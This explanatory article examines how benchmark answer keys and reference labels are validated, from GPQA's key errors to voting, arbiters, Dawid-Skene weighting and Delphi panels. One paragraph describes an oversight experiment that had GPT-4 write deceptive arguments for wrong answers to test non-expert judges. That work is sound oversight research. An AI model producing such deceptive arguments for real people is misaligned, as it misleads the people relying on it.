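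Even so, a chemist could easily choose the keyed answer. Only two of the four options list two equivalence points. The first gives 25 and 35 mL, and the second gives 25 and 30 mL. The bromide step takes 10 mL, which matches only the gap in the first option. Two validators could independently reason this way and match the key, and their agreement would hide the error in both volumes. Evaluation prompts include this question as a worked example with its answer, so it doesn't count toward models' scores.

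Cases like these change what a score above the ceiling means. A model that matches the answer key on flawed questions has become better at guessing what the writer intended, or at predicting the writer's mistakes. Rein points out that this is a real skill and can still distinguish between models. But it isn't the skill a science test is supposed to measure.

### How much two matches prove

Bayes' rule shows how far two matching answers should raise confidence in a key. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, since nobody has measured them for GPQA:

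- Before validation, 80% of keys are right.
- A validator matches a right key 80% of the time.
- A validator matches a wrong key 10% of the time.
- The two validators' answers are independent, once it is fixed whether the key is right.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions have correct keys, and two validators answer independently. If each validator matches a correct key 80% of the time, both match on 64% of those 800 questions, or 512. If each matches a wrong key 10% of the time, both match on 1% of the other 200, or 2. Of the 514 questions with two matches, 99.6% have correct keys.

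The result depends heavily on the assumption that each validator matches a wrong key only 10% of the time. Random guessing would match any key 25% of the time, so a 10% rate means validators can usually see that the keyed option is wrong. But a common misconception could draw them toward it. If each validator matches a wrong key 40% of the time, both match on 16% of the 200 wrong keys, or 32 questions. Of the 544 questions where both validators match the key, 512, or 94%, then have right keys. In a set of 198 questions, about 12 keys would be wrong instead of about one.

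The diamond set also admits some questions with one match and one miss, and these have weaker support:

| Chance that a validator matches a wrong key | Key right after two matches | Key right after one match and one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 40% | 94% | 73% |

The figures in the last column don't account for the second validator's admission of error. A convincing admission should raise them, but the size of the increase depends on how readily experts accept a wrong explanation.

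Even the 94% may be too high, because it assumes that the two validators make independent errors. If both learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, the second answer adds little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, whenever one validator matches a wrong key, the other does too. Both would then match 40% of the wrong keys, or 80 questions, and the share of right keys among the questions both matched would fall to 512 / 592, or 86%.

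The observed 65% match rate isn't enough to determine which case is closest to the truth. Under the first set of assumptions, 66% of answers would match the key. If instead 70% of keys are right and validators match wrong keys 30% of the time, exactly 65% would match. Two matches would then make a key about 94% likely to be right, assuming independence. Both sets of assumptions fit the data about equally well, but the second implies roughly 15 times as many wrong keys among the questions that pass.

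The test for difficulty slightly increases the share of wrong keys, because non-experts are unlikely to match a wrong key and this can make a question look hard. Suppose that non-experts match right keys 34% of the time and wrong keys 25% of the time. About 73% of questions with right keys would then meet the condition that at most one of three non-experts succeeds, compared with 84% of those with wrong keys. In the 94% case, this would lower the share of right keys to 93%. The drop would be larger if non-experts matched wrong keys less often.

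Two chemists who pick the same option after calculating different volumes have not confirmed each other's work. Rein suggests measuring this kind of false agreement by having writers and validators talk through each question to check whether they understood it in the same way. Comparing their written reasoning would achieve part of this with less effort.

### Scores in late 2026

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%. In Vals AI's results of September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on the diamond set at 95.45%, and 25 other entries scored above 90%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%.

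The differences between the top models' scores mean little. With 198 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point, and the choice of questions alone gives a score of 96% a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, meaning it no longer separates the leading models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the diamond set from its main index for the same reason and gave more weight to tests with private questions.

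GPQA remains useful for oversight experiments, which test non-expert judges. Recchia and colleagues adapted the diamond set for this purpose. For each question, they had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation for the answer marked correct as numbered steps. They also had it write a deceptive argument for a wrong option, which experts revised in 165 of 198 cases to make the error harder to spot. Experimenters can then test whether a judge finds the faulty step, as well as whether the judge picks the right answer.

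Twenty experts, 17 with PhDs in relevant fields, also checked GPQA's answer key when they reviewed rewritten step-by-step solutions to 198 of its questions. Recchia and colleagues marked seven of the questions (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer. For the other 191, the experts approved the rewritten solution in 143 cases and corrected or replaced it in 45. In the remaining three, they said only that the rewriting had added no new errors.

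The 3.5% is the best available estimate of the share of invalid diamond questions, but it could be too high, because a disagreement doesn't prove that the question's writer was wrong. It could also be too low, because the reviewers saw the keyed answer and an argument for it before they judged it, which makes an error easier to miss than if they had solved the question themselves. Their main task was also to write solutions and deceptive arguments, not to look for wrong keyed answers.

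*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looked for suspect answer keys without consulting new experts. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. The test-takers were AI models, and the audit ranked 19,164 questions from several benchmarks by how strongly the models' answers suggested that the key was wrong. It flagged six of the 165 diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%. On these questions, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an option other than the keyed answer.

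That pattern could mean either that the key is wrong and only strong models find the right answer, or that strong models have just enough knowledge to pick a tempting wrong option. GPQA's writers intended such options to mislead non-experts in the same way. The audit did not settle the question and treated all the GPQA keys as correct, because non-experts cannot reliably judge them. Its method would also miss any wrong key that strong models reproduce.

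The two rates are close, but they support each other only if they come from the same questions. If all seven of the questions that Recchia and colleagues flagged have wrong answer keys and the rest are right, a perfect solver would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, which is almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The model may have answered nearly every sound question correctly, or it may have missed some sound ones and matched some wrong keys, perhaps because the questions and answers, public since 2023, were in its training data. Comparing the questions it missed with the seven disputed ones would help show which happened.

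## Votes, arbiters and consensus meetings compared

GPQA's validators tested questions that already had an answer key, but many projects start without one. In those projects, several experts judge each item. When they disagree, the project needs a rule for turning their answers into one reference label, and applying that rule is called adjudication.

Researchers have not settled on a standard rule for how panels reach a decision. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies and counted 17 combinations of how panel members first looked at a case, how they decided and how they handled remaining disagreements. The panel decided as a group in 51 studies, and researchers combined individual judgments in 17. Only 29 studies described how they handled disagreements. Many reported a "consensus diagnosis", which could mean that the experts talked until they agreed or only that more than one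 expert took part. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) has since set out reporting standards for such panels.

It is also often unclear how researchers combined the labels in text datasets. Among publications with several labels per item to combine, Klie and colleagues found that 34% used majority voting and 14% had a skilled person decide case by case. They could not tell which method the researchers had used in 46%.

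### Five procedures and their assumptions

Each of the main procedures suits a different kind of error:

| Procedure | Rule | Errors it handles well |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Experts answer separately, and the most common answer becomes the label | Random slips that differ from one expert to the next |
| Any expert says yes | The label is "present" if at least one expert reports the finding | Oversights, provided experts rarely report things that aren't there |
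| Senior arbiter | Two or more experts answer separately, and another expert decides the items on which they differ | Mistakes that cause a split and that the arbiter would not make |
| Discussion until consensus | Experts answer separately, then discuss each disagreement until all of them accept one answer | Oversights and misunderstandings that a colleague can point out |
| Statistical weighting | A model estimates how reliable each expert is and weights the answers accordingly | Lasting differences in skill or leniency between experts |

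Researchers often adjust these rules, for example by requiring a supermajority, which is more than a bare majority. In *Ran Score* (2026), six chest radiologists separately labelled 450 written reports for 21 findings, and a label needed at least four votes. The researchers used no arbiter or discussion, so that the labels would preserve the normal variation between readers. An even number of voters can tie, leaving no majority. If each of the six radiologists were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a 3–3 split would happen on about 8% of yes-or-no items.

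### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one expert.

Now suppose that all three share a misconception that makes them wrong on 10% of the questions. If each is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 8/9 of the other questions. The majority is right on 96.6% of those, which comes to 86.9% of the full set. Adding experts helps much less than before:

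| Number of experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 90% |

No panel of this kind can pass 90%, however large, because every new member has the same misconception. Adding one expert with different training might help more than adding ten with the same training.

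Keeping only the unanimous items would not remove the errors caused by the shared misconception, because the experts are unanimous on every item it affects. With the misconception, 13.8% of the three experts' unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 1.5% if their errors were independent. That is slightly more than the 13.1% error rate of the majority vote on the full set.

Voting can even make labels worse. If each of three experts has a 40% chance of being right on a hard question, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. On a test where two-thirds of the questions are easy ones that the experts always get right and the rest are hard ones like this, each expert is right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 78.4% of the time. An average accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't guarantee that a vote will help.

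The "any expert says yes" rule misses fewer findings than a majority vote but produces more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. Three radiologists, whose errors are independent, each spot 75% of the fractures and wrongly report a fracture in 5% of the other images. A majority vote would find 42 of the 50 fractures and produce 7 false alarms. The "any expert says yes" rule would find 49 but produce about 135 false alarms. The rule makes sense when experts easily miss a finding but rarely report one that isn't there.

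### Weighting the experts

A plain vote treats the experts as equally reliable, but researchers who doubt this can weight the votes in advance. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), six people settled a sample of 160 disagreements between an AI system and non-expert staff over the records of stroke patients. The votes of the two senior physicians counted 0.7 each, a fourth-year medical student's 0.4, a second-year student's 0.2 and two first-year students' 0.1 each.

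Under these weights, the four students could not change the label when the two physicians agreed, because the physicians' combined weight was 1.4 and the students' was 0.8. When the physicians disagreed, the students' votes decided the label, so the least experienced members of the panel settled the cases that divided the most experienced.

Statisticians Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the weights from the answers themselves in 1979. Their model gives each expert an error table, which lists how often the expert gives each possible answer for each possible true answer. One reviewer might recognise 90% of flawed exam questions and wrongly reject 2% of sound ones, while a more lenient reviewer recognises only 40% of the flawed ones. Nobody knows the true answers, so the method estimates them and the error tables in turn:

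1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional label.
2. Compare each expert's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that expert's error table. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

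Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each possible true answer k,

P(k | the experts' answers) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × …

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true answer is k, and θⱼ(k, aⱼ) is the probability that expert j gives answer aⱼ when the truth is k. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose that 20% of exam questions are flawed. Two lenient reviewers each recognise 40% of the flawed questions and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. A third recognises 90% and wrongly rejects 2%. The two lenient reviewers call a question sound, and the third calls it flawed. The probability that a question is flawed and receives these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.065. The probability that it is sound and receives them is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.014. The question is flawed with a probability of about 82%, although two of the three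 reviewers called it sound.

The model can correct for a lenient or careless expert, but not for a shared misconception, because it assumes that experts err independently given the true answer. If the two lenient reviewers had learned the same wrong rule, their agreement would look like reliability, and the model could give less weight to the one reviewer who was right. The answers alone are also not enough to determine which label is which, because swapping "flawed" and "sound" throughout, and changing the error tables to match, fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote in effect assumes that the experts are right more often than not.

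The method also needs many answers from each expert. An error table has only two numbers to estimate when there are two possible answers, but 20 on a five-point scale. The method therefore suits large crowdsourcing projects better than three specialists judging a hundred cases. Even so, few dataset builders use it. Klie and colleagues found only two publications that did, and a third that tried a similar model but got better results from majority voting.

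### What an arbiter can and cannot correct

If two independent experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, both are right on 64%, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%. If an arbiter with accuracy a decides the disagreements, the final labels are right on 0.64 + 0.32a of the items.

An arbiter who is no better than the other two experts gives 89.6%, the same as a vote of three, because the third opinion decides every split in both methods. An arbiter who is right on 90% of the splits raises the result to 92.8%. Even a perfect arbiter can't raise it above 96%, because the arbiter never sees the 4% of items on which the first two experts made the same mistake.

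That share can be much larger in practice. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The first reviewers disagreed on 402 passages, which an ordinary arbiter would have seen. Adjudicators also received 389 passages in which only an AI model, GPT-5, had reported an error, and 43 from other sources. Medical experts found errors in about 84% of the 834 passages. In 70% of the comparisons between a first reviewer and a medical expert, the reviewer had accepted a passage in which the expert found an error. The reverse happened in 3%. All the passages had shown some sign of a problem, so these rates don't apply to the chatbots' answers in general.

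The adjudicators' rulings were also unreliable. Of the 114 passages that two medical experts adjudicated, the experts agreed on 81%. Both said "error" so often that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues in Munich used the arbiter design to test AI systems on the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They wrote 500 questions about 100 patients. Two oncologists from a panel of four answered each question without seeing each other's answers or any AI output. The pairs agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the team dropped the remaining 6.2%.

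The haematologist also classified each disagreement. In 39.2% of the settled cases, the two answers were equivalent or interchangeable, and in 36.4% the difference had no clinical importance. Only 8.4% were clinically significant. Much of the arbiter's work was therefore recognising that two differently worded answers meant the same thing.

The same haematologist later reviewed 115 cases in which an AI system's answer differed from the reference label, and judged the label wrong in 11. Because the review covered only these disagreements, it could not detect wrong labels that the AI system had matched. The haematologist had also settled the disputed labels originally, although an independent oncologist who reclassified 46 of the cases mostly agreed (kappa 0.67).

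The answers and cases an arbiter sees can also bias the labels. *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* (2026) tested software that looks for problems with braces in patients' photographs. Three experts set each label by majority, or by discussion if all three differed. When the software disagreed with them, an outside expert saw both answers and decided the final label. Knowing the software's answer could have influenced this expert. The expert reviewed only cases that would otherwise have counted against the software, so the review could raise its score but never lower it.

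*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) avoided both problems. Three-person panels set the reference answers before the analysis began and judged hard-to-score answers without knowing who or what had written them.

### Three retina specialists

The best direct evidence on what discussion adds comes from older medical-imaging studies, whose comparisons of procedures remain relevant even though their AI models are out of date. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage).

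Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until all three agreed. They agreed on a grade of "moderate or worse" for 210 photographs. Before the discussion, each specialist had graded between 74.4% and 82.1% of those 210 as moderate or worse, and their majority vote had done so for 185 (88.1%). Voting therefore missed fewer cases than any single specialist, and discussion added the remaining 25. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no disease at all.

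Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's grade for 113 photographs (6%), raising 97 and lowering 16. This pattern would be expected if one specialist noticed a small lesion and the other two saw it once it was pointed out.

Krause and colleagues looked at the causes of error in a second group of doctors. Three ophthalmologists, who had no part in the discussions, graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these cases and gave a likely reason for each:

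| Reason for the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 36% |
| Disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens | 20% |
| Disagreed about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage | 16% |
| Disagreed about how extensive the lesions were | 13% |
| Disagreed about whether a haemorrhage was present | 10% |
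| Other | 5% |

The largest group is plain oversights, which discussion is good at correcting. Artefacts are harder to correct by vote, because the same speck of dust appears in many photographs and can mislead the same doctors each time. If the eye has no other damage, the distinction between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage determines whether the grade is mild or moderate.

The meetings also exposed gaps in the grading scale. For example, the standard definitions did not make clear whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on more precise boundaries within the existing scale, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. They had also been using different rules for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre as a warning sign, while the study's protocol set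 the limit at one. After discovering this, they re-examined every image that the difference might affect.

Some of the benefit therefore came from better rules, not from debating individual photographs. A project could get part of this benefit by discussing a small pilot set, rewriting the instructions and then voting on the rest. The specialists said they had been more precise than doctors usually are, so the labels may reflect a stricter standard than the one used in everyday practice.

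The 88.1% compares the three specialists' votes with their own later opinion, so it does not measure accuracy. They also discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. If all three had missed the same lesion, the photograph would have kept its wrong grade and would not appear among the 210. The majority vote of the ophthalmologists, who took no part in the consensus, identified 83.8% of the 210.

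### Two panels on the same X-rays

A successful consensus meeting ends with everyone on the panel agreeing, so their agreement can't show whether the labels are good. A better test is to give the same items to two panels that have no contact and compare their final labels. A forceful member might sway one panel but not the other, so matching labels probably depend on the items and instructions rather than on who was on the panel.

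The d/2 bound applies to panels as well as individuals, so frequent disagreement between the two panels would show that their labels are unreliable. Comparing the panels still can't detect a mistake that both make.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, ran this test on 1,100 chest X-rays. They divided nine radiologists into two groups, and three from each group read every image. The readers looked for six findings, first alone and then in written, anonymous discussion with the other two members of their panel. After two rounds of discussion, a majority vote settled whatever remained. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual readers, and then between the two panels under each procedure:

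| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any reader says yes | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

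Majority voting beat individual readers on all six findings. Discussion clearly improved on the vote for only two, fractures and edema. The gain for enlarged hearts was tiny, discussion did not help with airspace opacity or pneumothorax, and agreement fell for nodules.

The reasons for disagreement explain much of this pattern. When radiologists missed a fracture, it was usually an oversight. Typically, individual readers overlooked a broken rib but quickly accepted it once a colleague mentioned it. Marking a fracture as present if any reader reported one worked as well as discussion. If most lone reports had been false alarms, they would have fallen on different images in the two panels and agreement would have dropped, as it did for airspace opacity.

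Readers judging enlarged hearts and edema have to decide where normal ends. Evidence sometimes settled the question, as when one reader measured a heart's width against that of the chest and convinced two others who had called it normal. With airspace opacity, the readers could all see the cloudy area but disagreed about what it was. One panel had 51 initial disputes over whether an image showed opacity or edema. After discussion, it settled on opacity in 20, edema in 11, both in 15 and neither in 5. Across the whole set, however, discussion did not bring the two panels closer to agreement on opacity.

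The nodule result partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers. Readers could hedge on whether a nodule was present, and the analysis counted a hedge as "present". The second panel hedged more often than the first, so some of the drop in agreement came from its greater caution.

One X-ray shows why the second panel is useful. Readers disagreed about whether there was a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. Each panel resolved its disagreement through discussion, but one decided that there was a pneumothorax and the other that there wasn't. With only one panel, the study would have recorded a consensus without revealing that another three radiologists could reach the opposite one.

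Duggan and colleagues recommend choosing the procedure according to the type of finding. They suggest counting a fracture as present if any reader reports it, agreeing on clear thresholds for edema and heart size before seeking consensus, and using a majority vote for opacities and nodules, which may require another kind of scan anyway.

Having a second panel judge every case doubles the work, but a sample can serve the same purpose. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of the tube that links the middle ear to the throat, divided its patients between two panels of three experts and gave 20 patients to both. An overlap this small gives only a rough estimate of how often the panels agree. If two panels agreed on 16 of 20 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Bertens and colleagues suggest having one panel judge some cases again without seeing its earlier decisions.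 This is easier to arrange, but any dominant member would be present both times.

### Rank, fatigue and blinding

Experts may stop disagreeing for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A junior doctor may defer to a professor, or the last person holding out may give in because they are tired. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, a critique of a method for assessing animal welfare, warns that a panel's stated conclusions may be those of its most opinionated or domineering members.

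The records of consensus meetings often don't show whether one persuasive member swayed the others. In the retinopathy study, one specialist's original grades matched the final consensus more closely (weighted kappa 0.91) than the other two's did (0.82 and 0.80). This specialist may have been the most careful of the three or the most persuasive.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had one qualified radiologist and two trainees grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Their agreement before the consensus meeting was low, with a kappa of 0.18. Two images with the same three initial grades could receive different final grades, because the panel followed no fixed rule. The readers may have noticed relevant details that the grades didn't capture, or the outcome may have depended on who argued more forcefully. The panel placed 23 of the 50 images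 in the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic.

In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease from written case histories. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94% after a meeting, but the experts' average confidence, which was 85% beforehand, did not rise. This fits compromise better than persuasion, because decisive new arguments should have made the experts more confident. However, learning that respected colleagues disagreed may have lowered their confidence and offset any such gain. 11 cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

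Researchers can reduce the influence of rank by hiding who said what. Data from breast screening in England suggest that seeing even one colleague's opinion can influence a reader's judgement. Two readers examine each mammogram there, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second agreed in 74.7% of cases if they knew this and 69.8% if they did not. In programmes with an arbiter, the extra agreement means some doubtful cases never reach the arbiter. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

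Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' names during discussion, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague. They also limited the number of rounds and then took a vote, which let the process end without anyone having to give in. Delphi rounds, in which experts repeatedly judge the same items anonymously, extend this approach. A confident comment can still sway a tired reader, even when it is anonymous.

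The simplest precaution is to record each expert's answer before discussion begins. In *From risk classification to clinical action* (2026), five clinicians judged cases of diabetic foot disease alone, and the researchers kept those votes. The panel then met to resolve its disagreements and froze the answer key before collecting any AI model's answers. Anyone with the votes can check how often the panel overruled its initial majority, and whether it usually moved toward the same person's answers.

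In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), by contrast, two nurses and two neurologists decided every label together from the start. They left no individual answers, so nobody can calculate how much they would have disagreed.

### When the choice makes little difference

Different ways of settling disagreements sometimes give nearly the same labels. In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer*, Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020) labelled cells in tumour samples from dogs as dividing or not. Two pathologists judged each cell separately. The team then settled their disagreements in two ways, once by a third pathologist's decision and once by consensus between the original two. The consensus labels included 30 more dividing cells, a difference of 0.22%. An AI model did almost equally well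 with either set of labels, scoring 0.790 with the consensus and 0.791 with the third pathologist's decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cells and false alarms.

The pathologists had disagreed on only 1,268 of 39,868 cells, or about 3%, in the first round of labelling. Neither procedure changed the labels they agreed on, so the choice between them could affect only those 1,268 cells. The difference of 30 cells is a net figure, so more labels may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

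The choice of method can matter even when it changes few answers. Discussion changed 6% of the grades in the retinopathy study, but most of the photographs showed healthy eyes. The majority vote had missed moderate or worse disease in 12% of the 210 photographs that showed it.

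## Delphi rounds: anonymous judgment with feedback

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of a consensus meeting while reducing the influence of senior or persistent members. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds in all.

### From bomb estimates to medical guidelines

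Researchers at RAND, which did much of its early work for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to get better forecasts and policy advice on questions where nobody had enough data to calculate an answer. In an early experiment, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. The later estimates were much closer together, but nobody could check whether they were more accurate.

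The work stayed secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described the method in a management journal, and companies began using it to forecast new technology. Since the 1980s, the biggest users have been in medical research, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Medical researchers use the method to write clinical guidelines, assess the quality of care and choose what a trial should measure.

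*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists four parts that a Delphi study needs. The first is anonymity. Experts answer privately and don't learn who gave which answer, which weakens the influence of dominant people. The second is repeated rounds, which let experts change their minds without losing face. The third is controlled feedback, which means the organiser decides what the panel sees between rounds, such as the median, the individual answers or the arguments for them. The fourth is a statistical summary of the last round, such as a median or a percentage, which becomes the group's result even if the experts still disagree.

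*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of Delphi in which experts whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider them. This brings out unusual knowledge, but nobody asks the majority for its reasons, so a mistake that most of the panel shares can go unexamined.

### When to stop

Khodyakov and colleagues list three common stopping points: the experts reach consensus, their answers become stable, or they complete a planned number of rounds. Organisers usually define consensus as a minimum share of experts who agree. In *Defining consensus* (2014), Diamond, Grant and colleagues examined 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Among those that used a percentage, the median threshold was 75%.

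When the organisers choose the consensus threshold matters more than the threshold itself, because someone who sets it after seeing the answers can decide which items pass. Of the 287 health studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 36% defined consensus beforehand, 3% did so afterwards, and 61% did not make the timing clear. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* describes a more careful approach, in which the organisers fixed a limit on the spread of the ratings in advance and allowed the study to end "with incomplete consensus".

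Consensus and stability are easy to confuse. Consensus compares the experts with one another in a single round, while stability compares their answers with those they gave in the round before. A panel can have either one without the other, as a small study of 12 health students shows. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, had the students rate eight statements about teamwork in three rounds. The table gives the share who agreed with two of the statements:

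| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 3 | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Statement 4 | 50% | 80% | 100% |

Statement 4 reached full consensus, but answers were still changing in the last round, so only a fourth round could have shown whether the agreement would hold. Opinion on statement 3 was fairly stable, without reaching consensus. Seven students agreed in every round, and the apparent swing arose because two others skipped the second round and then disagreed in the third. Holey and colleagues also reworded some statements between rounds, so some changes may reflect the new wording.

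If the experts are split over a reference label and the split stays stable from one round to the next, the organiser has a reason to stop. Another round would mostly tire the experts, and the organiser would do better to check the item for defects, send it to an arbiter or drop it.

### Adding a meeting between ratings

Medical researchers often add a face-to-face discussion and call the result a modified Delphi. RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the best-known version, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, to decide which patients should have a medical procedure. Typically, nine doctors independently rate each type of case from 1 (the harms far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the harms). They then meet, and each receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous spread of the others'. After discussing the cases, they rate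 them again in private.

The procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. A case also counts as uncertain, whatever its median, if at least three of the nine doctors rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. For example, the ratings 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, but the case is uncertain because three doctors gave low ratings and six gave high ones.

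Panelists are not anonymous in the meeting, so rank can influence the discussion. The private second rating limits that influence, because a junior doctor can stay silent in the meeting and still vote against the professor. The safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* followed a similar procedure in pairs.

### One question through three rounds

A genetics question shows how the rounds can work. It is easier than most GPQA questions, but it contains a trap for people who know the subject:

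A man and a woman are healthy, but each has a brother with a recessive disease, which appears only in people who inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The couple's parents are all healthy, and the disease is always visible at birth. The couple's first child is healthy. What is the chance that their second child will have the disease?

The correct answer is 3/32, or about 9.4%. A healthy person with an affected brother and healthy parents has a 2/3 chance of being a carrier, with one faulty copy of the gene. Both partners are therefore carriers in 4/9 of such couples, or 16 out of 36. A quarter of those 16 couples have an affected first child, which leaves 12. The other 20 couples cannot have an affected child. So 12 of the 32 couples with a healthy first child are at risk, and a quarter of those 12, or 3 of the 32, will have an affected second child.

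The trap is to multiply 4/9 by 1/4, which gives 1/9, and to ignore the first child. Suppose that three of five biologists (A, B and C) do this. D wrongly gives each partner a 1/2 chance of being a carrier and answers 1/16. Only E answers 3/32. The table follows the panel twice from the same first round, once with reasons in the feedback and once with only a count of the answers:

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2, with reasons | Round 3, with reasons | Round 2, counts only | Round 3, counts only |
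|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| B | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/32 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| C | 1/9 | 1/9 | 3/32 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| D | 1/16 | 1/9 | 3/32 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| E | 3/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/9 |

In the version with reasons, A, B and C explain that each birth is independent, so the first child is irrelevant. E writes that a healthy first child makes it less likely that both parents are carriers. D notices her error about carriers and moves to 1/9. A reworks the problem and sees that E is right. B and C still object that one birth cannot affect another. Before the third round, E replies with the count of 36 couples and adds that the first birth is evidence about the parents' genes even though it doesn't change them. The others check the count and change their answers, whereas a vote after the first round would have recorded 1/9.

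In the other version, the experts learn only that three of them answered 1/9, one answered 1/16 and one answered 3/32. D rechecks her work and joins the majority. E finds no mistake in her calculation and keeps her answer, but the next summary shows that the other four now answer 1/9. She decides that four people are unlikely to have made the same error, and changes her answer to match theirs. Her inference would be sensible if the four had erred independently, but they were all misled in the same way.

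Both panels end with five identical answers, but the first-round answers include a 3/32 that somebody should check. A 75% agreement threshold would have stopped the second panel after two rounds, when four of the five agreed. The label would still have been wrong, but E's objection would have stayed on record.

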